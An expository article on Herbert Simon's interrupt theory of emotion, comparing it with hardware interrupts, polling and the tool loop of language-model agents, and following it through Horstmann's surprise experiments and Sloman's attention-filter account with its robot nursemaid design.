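# Simon's interrupt theory of emotion and interrupts in language-model agents

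## Interrupts in computers and the workings of a language-model agent

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor break off its current work and attend to something else. In 1967, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon identified emotion with this mechanism. A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can use tools. Suppose an agent is halfway through reading a week of server logs when the server starts to run out of memory. The question is whether anything in the model or the software around it acts as an interrupt.

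### How a processor takes an interrupt

A processor works through a program one instruction at a time, such as adding two numbers, copying a value into memory or jumping to another address. A register (a small store inside the processor) holds the address of the next instruction. Without interrupts, the processor would keep following those addresses whatever the disk or the network card was doing. In the developer's manual for its 32-bit and 64-bit processors, Intel describes the usual effect of an interrupt as a forced transfer of execution from the running program to a special routine, the handler. Intel uses "interrupt" mainly for signals from outside the program, which come at unpredictable moments, and "exception" for problems the program itself causes, such as a division by zero.

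Take a program that is adding up a column of figures when the disk finishes a read for some other program.

1. The disk raises a signal, and the processor receives with it a number from 0 to 255, the vector, which identifies the kind of event.
2. The processor finishes the instruction it is executing.
3. It saves its place. An Intel processor copies three registers onto a reserved area of memory, the stack: the address of the next instruction, the code segment to which that address belongs, and a set of status flags.
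4. It jumps to the handler. The vector is an index into a table of handler addresses which the operating system filled in when the machine started.
5. The handler collects the data and wakes the program that was waiting for it. Its last instruction copies the saved registers back, and the addition carries on from the next figure.

The program doing the sums needs no code for any of this, but it may not get the processor back immediately, or at all. The handler belongs to the operating system, which may switch to another program and return to the first one later. The operating system may also end the first program, for example if that program tried to read memory it was not allowed to read.

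Processors take interrupts only between instructions, and Intel guarantees this for every interrupt. At that point, a few registers record exactly how far the program has got. Partway through an instruction, no register describes the unfinished work, so the processor would have no definite state to save and restore. A fault does arise in the middle of an instruction, but the processor normally returns the machine to its state before that instruction, then runs the handler.

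Most instructions are so short that the wait for the next boundary hardly matters, but some are long. An Intel instruction with a "repeat prefix" performs the same operation over and over, for instance to copy a large block of memory, and an urgent signal could have to wait for the whole copy. Intel therefore allows an interrupt at the end of each repetition, when the registers are already set up for the next one. Some instruction boundaries, however, are unsafe places to interrupt. Moving to a new stack can take two instructions, and a handler that ran between them would find half of the stack's address new and half old, so the processor holds certain events back during that time.

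### Masking and priority

Holding interrupts back on purpose is masking. An Intel processor has a flag for it, which one instruction clears and another sets, and while the flag is clear the processor does not act on ordinary ("maskable") hardware interrupts. A handler often runs with the flag clear so that a second signal can't break into the middle of its work. The risk is that software which masks interrupts for too long may lose some of them. There is also a nonmaskable interrupt, for events that no program should be able to shut out, and it ignores the flag. (While its own handler is running, the processor does block further nonmaskable interrupts, to keep the handler from interrupting itself.)

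When several signals are waiting at the same boundary, an Intel processor handles the one in the highest priority class first and keeps lower-priority interrupts waiting. Intel defines nine classes, with a reset or a serious hardware error at the top and nonmaskable interrupts above maskable ones. Windows also gives each interrupt a level. While a handler at one level is running, a signal at a higher level can interrupt it, and signals at lower levels wait until it has finished.

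### The timer and preemption

Disks and keyboards raise interrupts to report events, but a timer raises them merely because time has passed. In *Mechanism*, a chapter of their operating systems textbook, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) explain why this is useful. The operating system is itself a program, so while another program occupies the processor, the operating system isn't running and can't do anything, including stop the other program.

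An operating system can rely on programs to hand control back to it. Programs often request services from the system, such as opening a file or sending a message, and each request returns control to it. Some systems add a "yield" request that only returns control. Early versions of the Macintosh system worked this way, and Reineke, in *Limited Direct Execution*, also lists Windows 3.x and the Atari ST. But a program stuck in an endless loop makes no requests, and under this scheme the only remedy is to restart the machine.

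A timer interrupt lets the operating system regain control without the running program's cooperation. A clock raises an interrupt every so many milliseconds, the running program halts, and a handler in the operating system takes over. The operating system's scheduler then picks which program runs next. If it picks a different program, the operating system stores the old program's registers, loads the new program's registers, and returns from the interrupt into the new program. Preemption is stopping a running task before it has finished so that a more urgent one can run, and the timer makes it possible even when the running program would never give up control. The Arpaci-Dusseaus trace the idea back to a time-sharing system that John McCarthy and colleagues described in 1963.

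Switching from one program to another took roughly 6 microseconds on a 200-megahertz machine in 1996, and it takes less than one microsecond on later processors of 2 or 3 gigahertz.

### Polling

A program can also learn about events by polling, which means checking at intervals whether something has happened instead of receiving a signal when it does. In the simplest version, the operating system sends the disk a command and then reads the disk's status register repeatedly until it no longer shows "busy". *I/O Devices*, another chapter by the Arpaci-Dusseaus, gives a timeline in which a program computes for five ticks, waits five for the disk, and computes for five more. The processor spends the five ticks of waiting rereading the status register if it polls constantly, but with an interrupt it can run a second program during that time and return to the first when the disk signals.

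Polling less often frees processor time but delays the response, because an event that occurs just after one check has to wait for the next. To be sure of responding within 20 microseconds, a program would have to check 50,000 times a second.

Polling is sometimes better than using interrupts. If a device is so fast that the first check usually finds it finished, polling takes less time than switching to an interrupt handler and back. For devices of unpredictable speed, the Arpaci-Dusseaus suggest polling briefly, then falling back on an interrupt. Too many interrupts can also cause livelock. For example, a web server flooded with network packets may spend all its time in handlers and never run the program that answers requests. Polling works better in this case because the operating system controls when it checks for more packets.

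The contrast with polling is less sharp at the lowest level, where a processor discovers an interrupt by checking, once per instruction cycle, whether a signal is pending. Unlike ordinary polling, this check is built into the hardware and doesn't slow the running program. It also happens whatever the program does, whereas a programmer can forget to write a polling loop or put its checks too far apart.

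### What runs when an agent runs

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The context is the sequence of tokens the network receives as input. It consists of instructions, the user's request, and whatever the model and its tools have added since.

In one forward pass, the network runs the tokens of the context through a fixed stack of layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and starts the next pass, in a cycle called the generation loop. A reply of 500 tokens ordinarily takes about 500 passes, one after another. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

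Done naively, each pass would repeat nearly all the work of the one before it. The way around this depends on attention, the operation through which a token draws on earlier ones. For the token at position $t$, an attention layer computes three vectors, a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer's output is a weighted average of the values so far, and the weights depend on how well the query matches each key:

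$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The sums run only over positions up to $t$, so later tokens cannot change the keys or values of earlier ones. The software therefore keeps all the keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache. The first pass processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. Each later pass computes vectors only for one new token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

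*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading open-weight models (models whose developers publish the network's parameters) now mix full attention with other kinds of layer. Some of these other layers store the past in a single matrix of fixed size, $S$, instead of a KV cache. They update it with each token by a rule of the form $S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ come from the new token. Software can return a KV cache to its state ten tokens ago by deleting the last ten entries, but the matrix has no separate entry for each token, so the software needs a copy that it saved at the time.

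Between two passes through the network, the tokens so far are enough to establish where the agent is in its work. The stored state saves time, but software that lost it could rebuild it by running the same tokens through the network again.

The model itself only produces text. The scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, turns that text into action. Its instructions to the model list the tools and give a format for requesting them. A tool call is generated text in that format that names a tool and gives its inputs. When one appears, the scaffold pauses the generation loop, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and restarts the loop. Yakushev and colleagues call this the Thought-Action-Observation loop, after work by Yao and colleagues in 2023. For the agent reading server logs, one round might consist of a thought (Tuesday's log looks normal, so Wednesday's is next),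 an action (a call to the tool that opens files) and an observation (the text of Wednesday's log). A long task takes hundreds of rounds.

Now the server begins to run out of memory while the model is generating its thoughts about Wednesday. A separate monitoring program may raise an alarm at once, but the network computes only from the tokens in its context, so the alarm cannot affect it until the scaffold adds it there. In the plain sequential cycle, the scaffold adds something only when a tool returns or the user takes a turn. The alarm might have to wait for the end of a forward pass, which is typically a small fraction of a second, for the end of the model's whole train of thought, or for a tool that takes an hour to finish. Yakushev and colleagues say that taking turns is not enough for voice assistants, self-driving cars, or agents that monitor a continuous stream of logs for faults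 such as memory leaks and runaway processes.

### Functional roles

A functional role is a job within a larger system, defined by what triggers it and what it causes. Mechanisms that are built differently fill the same role if they do the same job.

Whether polling and interrupts fill the same role depends on how the role is described. If the role is to let a waiting program know that the disk has finished, a bare polling loop and an interrupt both fill it. Only the interrupt does if the role is to leave the processor free for other work and call it back when the disk has finished. Many parts of a language-model agent would fit a description as loose as the first. A description that mentioned registers and instruction boundaries would fit only processors, and so would exclude even human minds.

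## Simon's 1967 argument that a serial mind needs an interrupt system

In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, a 1963 article in *Science*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser disputed the idea that machines would come to think as people do. He named three features of human thinking that no existing or planned program had: it is part of a cumulative process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotions and feelings and never entirely loses that association, and, like almost all human activity, it serves several motives at once.

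Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that this fairly described the programs of the day, some of which he had helped to write. Emotions played almost no part in them, and most seemed to pursue a single top-level goal. But he thought fairly ordinary mechanisms could supply both emotion and multiple motives, and he set out to add them to the existing theories. His subject was human behaviour, so he put aside the question of what computers could do, and he left growth to another paper.

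Simon first deals with multiple motives without appealing to emotion. He introduces emotion only when he reaches a problem that the other mechanisms can't solve.

### A serial processor with a hierarchy of goals

Simon begins by assuming, as most information-processing theories of thinking did at the time, that the central nervous system basically works serially, doing only a few things at a time, and that a tightly organised hierarchy of goals directs behaviour.

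Simon's claim that a serial mind does only "a few things at a time" needs a unit of time and a unit for counting things. Any serial system can do many things in a minute, and an observer who checks only occasionally can't tell whether it did them in turn or all at once. Simon therefore sets the unit of time at about 100 milliseconds, roughly what the simplest reflex needs, and counts things in "chunks", each a single familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. He claims that the processes of any tenth of a second affect only about seven of all the chunks in short-term and long-term memory, a number he takes from the psychologist George Miller. Larger processes are sequences of these small steps, and they can be slow. Memorising a pair of nonsense syllables with few associations takes about 30 seconds, and not much else can happen meanwhile.

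One kind of evidence for this is that people can attend to only a few chunks at once, both in everyday life and in the laboratory. Simon also argues from design. If two components of a mind work at the same time and each uses results that the other has stored in memory, each needs information about how recent those results are. The more often they exchange results, the more closely they must be synchronised. They therefore need a synchroniser, which Simon argues will itself be serial. He says people can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only under a supervising program of this kind.

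This argument rests on the difficulty of building a highly parallel system. Simon mentions in a footnote that Walter Reitman had such a model, ARGUS, but it was not yet developed enough to judge. The argument also allows some parallel work. Two components that seldom exchange anything need very little synchronising, so a background process that monitors for trouble and only occasionally sends a signal would not make behaviour incoherent. Simon's theory later needs such a process.

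Simon's example of a goal hierarchy is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. The program walks one block, crosses an intersection, checks whether it has reached the 1400 block, and repeats if it hasn't. Walking one block is itself a smaller routine that repeats a left step, a right step, and a check for the end of the block. An interpreter, the part of the system that carries out instructions in order, works down through the routines until it finds a step it can perform directly, keeping its place at every level.

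Every step in such a system serves the routine above it and, through it, the top goal. But hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt people even when it has nothing to do with their current goal. People can also pursue several goals at once. Someone giving a talk may want to please or impress the audience as well as inform it, and watches the listeners' faces and adjusts to them.

### Serving several goals without emotion

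A routine needs some rule for stopping, because without one control would never return to the level above. Simon lists four such rules, and programs that played chess already used rules of this general kind. For a program that is looking for its next move, they would work as follows:

- Aspiration achievement: the search stops when it reaches its goal, for example a move that leads to checkmate.
- Satisficing: the search stops at a result that is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn.
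- Impatience: the search stops when it has used up a certain amount of time, and the program perhaps plays the best move so far.
- Discouragement: the search stops when the program has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed.

A routine can combine these rules. All four are forms of goal termination, in which the routine ends because of its own progress or the time it has spent, regardless of what happens elsewhere.

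The simplest way for a serial system to serve several goals is to queue them. If a new goal arises while the system is busy, it waits until the current program ends. Queuing works for any number of needs if together they take up, on average, only a small fraction of the available time, and if the system notices each need long enough before it becomes vital. An animal, for example, must get hungry while it still has enough reserves to last until it finds food. For regular needs such as sleep, Simon adds time allocation, a fixed cycle in which each goal has its own phase.

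A single goal can also contain many criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman at dinner who wants to satisfy his hunger, but only with food that his culture accepts, such as roast beef that he has bought legally and that someone has cooked. He also wants to eat it with a knife and fork, in his dinner jacket. Simon sees no need to call any one of these criteria "the goal". For deciding when to stop, it would be just as accurate to say that the man's goal is to dine in his jacket, though Simon allows that hunger may be the more fundamental goal in some other sense. The chess programs that he and his colleagues wrote already worked like this. In choosing a move, they took account of protecting their pieces, developing them, controlling the centre and restricting the opponent's mobility.

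Simon answers Neisser's point about multiple motives by arguing that a serial system can serve many of them. He attributes the apparent single-mindedness of 1960s programs largely to the limited criteria their programmers gave them. He uses "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, so in his sense a system can have plenty of motivation without any special mechanism for emotion.

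### Why deadlines defeat a queue

An organism must achieve some goals by a certain time to survive, but a queue ensures only that each goal will eventually get its turn. Simon gives no figures, but a small example shows how badly a queue can fail.

Suppose someone starts a 60-minute task. At minute 10, a need arises that takes 3 minutes to meet and is due by minute 20. If the need waits in a queue until the task is done, the person meets it at minute 63, 43 minutes late.

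The other mechanisms do no better, except by luck. Impatience would help if the task's time limit happened to run out by minute 17, the last moment at which a 3-minute job can start. Extra criteria would help if the person had foreseen the need and built it into the task. A fixed cycle could reserve a 3-minute slot for the need if it were foreseen, but to be safe it would have to begin a new slot every 7 minutes, taking up three-sevenths of the person's time whether or not the need ever arose.

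Now suppose the person looks up from the task at regular intervals and deals at once with anything urgent. If they look up every 9 minutes, they notice the need at minute 18 and finish with it at minute 21, a minute late. If they look up every 8 minutes, they notice it at minute 16 and finish in time, at minute 19, but only because of when the need arose. If it had arisen just after the check at minute 8, it would have been due just after minute 18, and they would still have finished at minute 19, too late.

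To succeed in every case, the person has to allow for a need that arises immediately after a check. Let $L$ be the longest unchecked stretch, the longest time the person can go on without being able to notice or act on anything new. Let $h$ be the time it takes to handle the need, and $D$ the time between the need's arising and its deadline. The person always succeeds only if

$$L + h \le D.$$

Here $D$ is 10 minutes and $h$ is 3 minutes, so $L$ can be at most 7 minutes. Suppose the person checks every 7 minutes and a need arises just after the check at minute 7. The person notices it at minute 14 and finishes at minute 17, just before it is due.

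The inequality assumes that checking and switching take no time and that only one urgent need arises at once. If two such needs could arise together, each taking 3 minutes and both due 10 minutes later, handling them would take 6 minutes, and $L$ could be at most 4. A single interruption also delays the original task, which now ends at minute 63, or later if the person has trouble finding their place again.

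### The two requirements

An organism with needs like this must have an interrupt system, Simon argues, and such a system has to meet two requirements:

1. A certain amount of processing must go on "continuously, or almost continuously", so that the system can notice conditions that call for interrupting its ongoing programs. This noticing runs substantially in parallel with the work on the current goal, although in fact the parallelism may come from "high-frequency time sharing of a single serial processor".
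2. When a real-time need of high priority comes up, the noticing program must have the power to break off whatever is running and set it aside. The system may abandon the interrupted work for good or return to it once it has met the need.

A mechanism fills the interrupt role if it can both notice a need that arises during a task and put the task down to deal with it. A person with a 60-minute task who noticed the need at minute 10 but couldn't put the task down would know from then on that they were going to be late. If they could put the task down but didn't notice the need, they would have no reason to stop.

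Simon's theory is consistent because it allows time-sharing, so a mind that does one thing at a time can still keep watch if it switches back and forth quickly enough. Polling can therefore fill the role if the checks are frequent enough and can make the system drop its current task.

Simon doesn't say how often the system must check. The inequality suggests that the answer depends on which needs the system has to meet. A check every seven minutes is enough for the example above but too slow for avoiding a falling stone. The same system may therefore fill the interrupt role for slow needs but not for fast ones.

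Simon's wording also doesn't require the system to save the work it sets aside. An Intel processor saves its place before it runs a handler, but a system that threw away its unfinished work every time would still meet his second requirement.

Some programs already had similar mechanisms. EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's simulation of rote learning, modelled a person memorising syllables from a memory drum, a rotating device that shows one item after another. The program could detect that the drum had turned, stop processing the old syllable and switch to the new one.

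Simon presents the need for an interrupt system as a consequence of serial processing, but his argument would also hold for a mind that did much of its thinking in parallel. A person who could pursue ten lines of thought at once would still have only one pair of legs, and if a car swerved towards them as they walked to the shops, something would have to interrupt the walk.

### What can interrupt, and what the interruption sets off

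Simon describes a threshold interrupt for bodily needs. Each drive, such as hunger or thirst, has a level that rises with the hours since the organism last met the need, generally faster when the body stores less of what it needs. When the level reaches that drive's threshold, the goal of meeting that need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever program is running.

The inequality also shows where a threshold should lie. If an animal's water lasts 72 hours, and it may take 2 hours to notice its thirst and 10 hours to find more water, its thirst has to become urgent by hour 60 at the latest. A lower threshold would be safer but would interrupt the animal's other activities more often than necessary.

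Bodily needs are one of three classes of real-time need that Simon distinguishes:

- Needs that arise from uncertain events in the environment. "Loud" stimuli, which may be sounds, sights or anything else, warn of danger. People are more likely to notice them if they are intense and unexpected.
- Physiological needs. Internal stimuli usually warn that some store in the body is about to run out.
- Cognitive associations. A memory can set off a stimulus as loud as one from the senses, for example when a chain of thought arouses anxiety.

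All of these are warnings of some kind. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a chapter of a later book on suffering, extends the theory to opportunities. A shopper who sees a favourite chocolate may forget what they came in for and start planning how to get it, and the chapter treats this sudden desire as an interrupt, just like fear. It also distinguishes fear from the detection of a threat. A person may notice a threat and carry on, because a further evaluation of its importance and urgency determines whether it interrupts them. Simon's second requirement contains the same idea, since it limits interruption to high-priority needs.

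Simon says that the nature of the interrupting stimulus helps to determine which program replaces the old one, much as an interrupt's number leads a processor to the right handler. The response can be a simple startle or a long, organised chain of actions. His example of the second is a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching.

Simon distinguishes three of the effects of an interrupting stimulus. In the central nervous system, it interrupts the current goals and replaces them with new ones, which produces emotional behaviour, among other things. It also arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating, and it produces feelings of emotion. Simon models only the replacement of goals and largely ignores the other two effects.

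Sudden intense stimuli disrupt the brain's electrical rhythms. Simon takes this disruption, with some support from others, to be an interruption of the interpreter that manages the goal hierarchy. He thinks the change in the brain then causes bodily arousal. His main evidence comes from a 1951 review by Donald Lindsley, which reports that animals still display normal emotional behaviour after surgery has destroyed much of the connection between the central and autonomic nervous systems. Simon concludes that the arousal can't cause the behaviour. He assumes that feelings come last, when the person senses the body's arousal. He suggests this assumption is not implausible but offers no evidence for it.

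This ordering lets Simon study goal replacement without first having a theory of feeling. It also means that the mechanism he calls emotion could, in principle, operate without arousal or feeling, though whether it should then be called emotion is a separate question.

### An experiment on surprise

Simon's paper reports no new experiment. Horstmann (2006), in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise*, tested directly whether an unexpected event halts an action already under way. Earlier studies had found that people press a button more slowly after a surprise, but a slow response may only mean that the person started late. To have an action visibly in progress, Horstmann asked people to tap two neighbouring keys in alternation with their index fingers, as fast as they could. They tapped about eight times a second.

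In the first experiment, 33 people watched letters appear one at a time in a small frame at the centre of a screen. A T meant start or keep tapping, and an H meant rest. The participants believed the study was about how quickly they could start and stop. After more than 60 of these signals, when they had just begun to tap, a second T signalled them to continue, and at the same instant four or eight new shapes appeared around the frame without warning.

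Horstmann counted an interruption when two successive periods of 200 milliseconds contained no taps. By that standard, 26 of the 33 people stopped. They stopped faster than they had when instructed to stop at an H. Their last tap came on average 162 milliseconds after the shapes appeared, compared with 254 milliseconds after the H. The pause lasted 974 milliseconds on average, but some people probably paused for longer than Horstmann could measure, because the signal ended after 1.4 seconds.

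Three further experiments varied the shapes. The four together gave these averages:

| Measure | Average over the four experiments |
| --- | --- |
| People who stopped tapping | 78% |
| Time from the event to the stop | 214 ms |
| Length of the pause | 995 ms |
| Surprise, as people rated it from 0 to 10 | 7.2 |

The averages obscure a weaker result in the last experiment, where only 4 of 12 people stopped when a single new object appeared, compared with 9 of 12 when there were four different ones. Pauses were also shorter with the single object (796 milliseconds versus 1,064). Horstmann thinks some people in the single-object group may have paused too briefly to meet his criterion.

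The result fits both of Simon's requirements well. The participants were concentrating on small letters in the middle of the screen, so some process was registering events elsewhere while they worked. That process could also halt the tapping against their intentions, just as the letter signaled them to continue. Horstmann attributes this to a detector that continuously and unconsciously compares events with the person's expectations.

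But the shapes were harmless and called for no action beyond looking and deciding that they didn't matter. The experiment therefore shows a goal losing control of behaviour for about a second, but it can't show an urgent new goal taking over. Each person also contributed only one surprise, since a repeated event soon stops being surprising.

Horstmann also compares his timings with the body's responses. After an unannounced change in a stimulus, the heart begins to slow at around 500 milliseconds, and the skin's electrical conductance begins to rise after 1,000 to 1,500. People had stopped tapping well before either response. This agrees with Simon's view that bodily arousal is a consequence of the interruption, though Horstmann warns that the figures come from different experiments with different stimuli.

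Stopping a movement is a narrower effect than interrupting a goal, which should also disturb thinking. Earlier work had shown that surprise recruits a brain mechanism that suppresses movement throughout the body, apparently through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. In *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) examined whether this mechanism also disrupts thinking. They recorded brain activity from the scalps of healthy people and from inside the subthalamic nucleus of people with Parkinson's disease during a task that involved remembering words. They concluded that it does, which brings the evidence closer to the kind of interruption Simon described.

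### Interruption and disruption

Simon, following the psychologist Donald Hebb, holds that an emotional stimulus more often interrupts behaviour than disrupts it, although people often speak of emotion as wrecking performance. Most responses to interruption are adaptive, because the organism either inherited or learned them. The soldier who drops his rations and runs for cover is responding adaptively to an interruption.

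*Unexpected sounds induce a rapid inhibition of eye‐movement responses* gives a small laboratory example of a helpful interruption. Participants had to look towards a target or, in a harder version of the task, away from it. Unexpected sounds inhibited both kinds of eye movement. In the harder version, they also reduced errors, apparently because this brief inhibition made it easier to avoid reflexively glancing at the target.

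In Simon's account, stimuli disrupt behaviour when they are persistent as well as intense. They keep interrupting the response after it has begun, so the person never manages an organised reaction to the original stimulus. For example, someone reading the instructions for silencing an alarm might lose their place every time it sounds. If the job takes 3 uninterrupted minutes and the alarm goes off every 2, they will never finish, however quickly they noticed the problem. Similarly, arriving network packets interrupt a web server in livelock so often that it can't finish processing them. A related loss of control over attention, which the philosopher Aaron Sloman called perturbance, is central to his later account of emotion.

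A good interrupt system has to let urgent things through and then protect the response from further interruptions long enough for it to finish. A processor can provide this protection by masking interrupts while a handler runs, but Simon's two requirements don't include it.

### Learning and other people

Simon describes two ways learning can change an organism's interrupt system. Stimuli can gain the power to interrupt as new associations form, or lose it as they become familiar and stop mattering. The organism can also acquire new responses to an interruption or improve the ones it has.

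Simon's example is an unskilled cyclist who tries to hold a conversation. At first, the cyclist keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice the interruptions become rare, because the cyclist's goal changes from conversing to conversing while keeping balance. Balance is then part of the current goal and no longer needs an interrupt. The cyclist also learns to make small adjustments, whereas beginners tend to overcorrect and so cause the next interruption.

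Simon expects signs of emotion to fade along with the interruptions. He concludes that emotionality accompanies real-time needs, especially those that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. Learning can also make responses worse, since someone who fails to meet an urgent need and suffers for it may respond more hastily and less suitably the next time. He notes that the classic methods for producing neurosis in laboratory animals place excessive real-time demands on them.

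Simon thinks a satisfactory theory has to explain why situations that involve other people are typically more emotional than those that don't. He argues that real-time needs arise where the environment changes quickly and unpredictably, and that other people are the most active and most important part of the human environment. Anyone doing a task around other people has to follow their reactions as they happen.

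As children grow up, they learn more cues that another person's reaction calls for attention, so more things can interrupt them. They also learn to predict people and to forestall or handle their reactions, which reduces the need for interruption. Similarly, an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful as he gets better at predicting their responses to him. Simon admits that the theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. From common observation, he suggests that social situations seem to grow more emotional through adolescence and then gradually less so in adult life. This doesn't test the theory, because the opposite pattern would have fitted it equally well.

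Simon makes a firmer prediction about rats. A hungry rat searching a maze for food can also learn where in the maze it gets an electric shock, although the shock has nothing to do with food. He argues that the shock interrupts the search and activates a different response, and the rat learns what is relevant to that response. If so, a hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt and should learn less about anything besides food.

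That prediction implies that whether a drive interrupts depends on the strength of the current goal, and not only on whether the drive has passed a threshold. The same stimulus might therefore interrupt a half-hearted search but not a desperate one. Simon doesn't say how a mind weighs the drive against the goal, or how it could do so quickly enough to be useful.

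## Insistence, attention filters and loss of control in Sloman's account

A mind with an interrupt system has to decide which interruptions to allow, and deciding takes time. If twenty things came up during a 60-minute task and a person needed a minute to judge whether each one mattered, the judging would take 20 minutes, even if none of them deserved attention. Simon's second requirement reserves interruption for high-priority needs, so a busy mind needs a quick way to identify them.

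Aaron Sloman and his colleagues worked on this problem for decades. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Sloman developed the idea in a 1987 article, and Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) turned it into the specification for a computer program in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*.

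### Independent motives

Beaudoin and Sloman hold that no single top goal explains human behaviour, because people have several sources of motives that don't derive from one another. In their account, a motive is usually a goal that arises when someone detects a problem or an opportunity. The mechanisms that produce motives keep working whatever the person is doing, much like Simon's noticing process, so a motive can exist without the person ever considering it.

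Considering a motive takes capacity that the person may need for something else. People can't assess and plan for many motives at once, so they have to ration their thinking as well as their actions. Beaudoin and Sloman use the term deliberation scheduling for deciding what to think about next. This has to be quick, or it would use up the time it is meant to save.

### Insistence and the filter

Sloman's answer is to do the first sorting without any deliberation. A fast, fallible mechanism gives each new motive a degree of insistence, a rough estimate of its importance and urgency. An attention filter then lets the motive through only if it is insistent enough. In the simplest version, if $I(m)$ is the insistence of a motive $m$, and $\theta(g)$ is the filter's threshold while the mind is working on a goal $g$, then $m$ gets attention only if

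$$I(m) > \theta(g).$$

The threshold rises when the current goal is important and urgent. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) give the example in *Mental Perturbance* of a hungry robot that detects a rare source of energy. The robot would normally stop what it was doing and consider approaching the source. If something is attacking it, the threshold is higher, and the opportunity may never reach its deliberation.

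The filter also offers a mechanism for Simon's prediction that hungrier rats are harder to interrupt, since hunger could raise the threshold.

Beaudoin and colleagues point out that comparing a single number for insistence with a single threshold is a simplification. A parent may learn to see certain situations as dangerous to their child, and such threats might capture attention without any numerical comparison. Any attention filter has to sort motives without fully evaluating them, so it will sometimes let trivial ones through and keep important ones out.

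### What insistence leaves out

Once a motive has attention, the person can assess it more slowly. Beaudoin and Sloman name four things to assess.

Some things matter to a person in themselves, and others have only derivative *importance*, as a means to something else. A means to a very important end may be unimportant if there are other ways to reach it. For example, catching a particular train to a job interview matters much less if another one leaves ten minutes later.

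*Urgency* has two forms. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive at all. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of 15 minutes. The $D$ in the inequality $L + h \le D$ was a deadline of this kind. Gradual urgency means that the result gets steadily worse with delay, as when a student loses 5 points for each day that an essay is late. The student has no single deadline to use as $D$. Urgency doesn't always increase with time. Someone who misses the season for planting seeds can wait for the next one.

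*Cost* includes the time needed to make a plan and any other goals the person would have to give up. An *opportunity* is a situation that lowers the cost. For example, a minor errand may deserve attention now because the person is passing the shop.

These judgements aren't always numerical. Beaudoin and Sloman imagine an administrator who won't tolerate unjustified discrimination. When he recognises it in a proposal, he opposes the proposal without first giving his principle a weight. A person may also have no common scale for comparing a goal that serves their health with one that serves their friendships. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive (anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C), but they say that real preferences aren't always transitive.

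Insistence leaves out most of this. People also use rules of thumb in the slower assessment when they are short of time, but only for motives that already have their attention. Insistence determines whether a motive gets attention in the first place, and it can be completely unrelated to the motive's importance or urgency. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme example of an earworm, a tune that keeps coming to mind although it is neither important nor urgent.

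### The robot nursemaid

To make the theory precise enough to program, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a nursery of robot babies. The babies wander between areas, and they can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill, or hit one another if an area gets crowded. Robot nannies watch them. The nannies can carry a baby or find a route, but they can't communicate with one another or move to another section without an order. They report to the nursemaid, a stationary machine outside the nursery that does the planning and sends them instructions. The nursemaid can't deal with every report. Beaudoin and Sloman treat the nannies as the nursemaid's senses and limbs, so the whole system models one mind.

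A motive signal is a report that calls for action. It contains an intensity, the name of the sender, and a description of the situation. The sender computes the intensity by a simple rule. For a baby near a ditch, the intensity is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the ditch. For a low battery, it rises as the charge falls, and for a dead robot, it is fixed and high. Insistence is based on this intensity. The sender can compute it without information about the nursemaid's current task, and the filter doesn't need any information about babies.

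Beaudoin and Sloman describe a short episode:

1. At time 12, the nursemaid infers that area 2 holds four babies, one more than is safe, and sends itself a signal of intensity 3.
2. At time 14, a nanny reports that a baby called Bi has a low battery, with intensity 4.
3. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first, by having a nanny move a baby to area 1. Then it starts to plan for Bi.
4. At time 16, while it is still planning, its monitoring process infers that an older baby, Bc, is nowhere to be seen. This signal has intensity 5, and it interrupts the planning.
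5. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area. It also sets itself to send a nanny to search if Bc is still missing a little later.
6. It returns to Bi and orders a nanny to take it to the recharging point in area 4. To avoid crowding there, it has another baby moved to area 3.
7. There is still no news of Bc, so it sends a nanny to the only section it hasn't checked.

The signal about Bc gets through. The nursemaid takes a quick first step towards finding the baby, then returns to its earlier work while it waits for the result.

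During this time another baby, Ba, also has a low battery, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it. Beaudoin and Sloman don't say whether the filter stopped a signal about Ba or the nursemaid just hadn't reached it, but the design calls for a filter that can stop such a signal. Suppose the nursemaid is planning to rescue a baby near a ditch, and the filter's threshold has risen to 6. A nanny sends a signal of intensity 4 about Ba's battery, and the filter stops it, so the nursemaid spends no time on it. Then another nanny finds a baby at the edge of a ditch and sends a signal of intensity 9, which gets through and interrupts the planning.

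Ba's signal may still get through later, because its intensity rises as the battery drains and the threshold falls once the nursemaid has finished with the ditches. If neither happens soon enough, Ba's battery runs out. The filter therefore makes $L$, the longest unchecked stretch, different for different needs. The nursemaid can act on a baby at the edge of a ditch almost at once, but it may be unable to act on a low battery for a long time. That is acceptable as long as the needs that wait longest also have the latest deadlines, and the rules for intensity have to ensure this.

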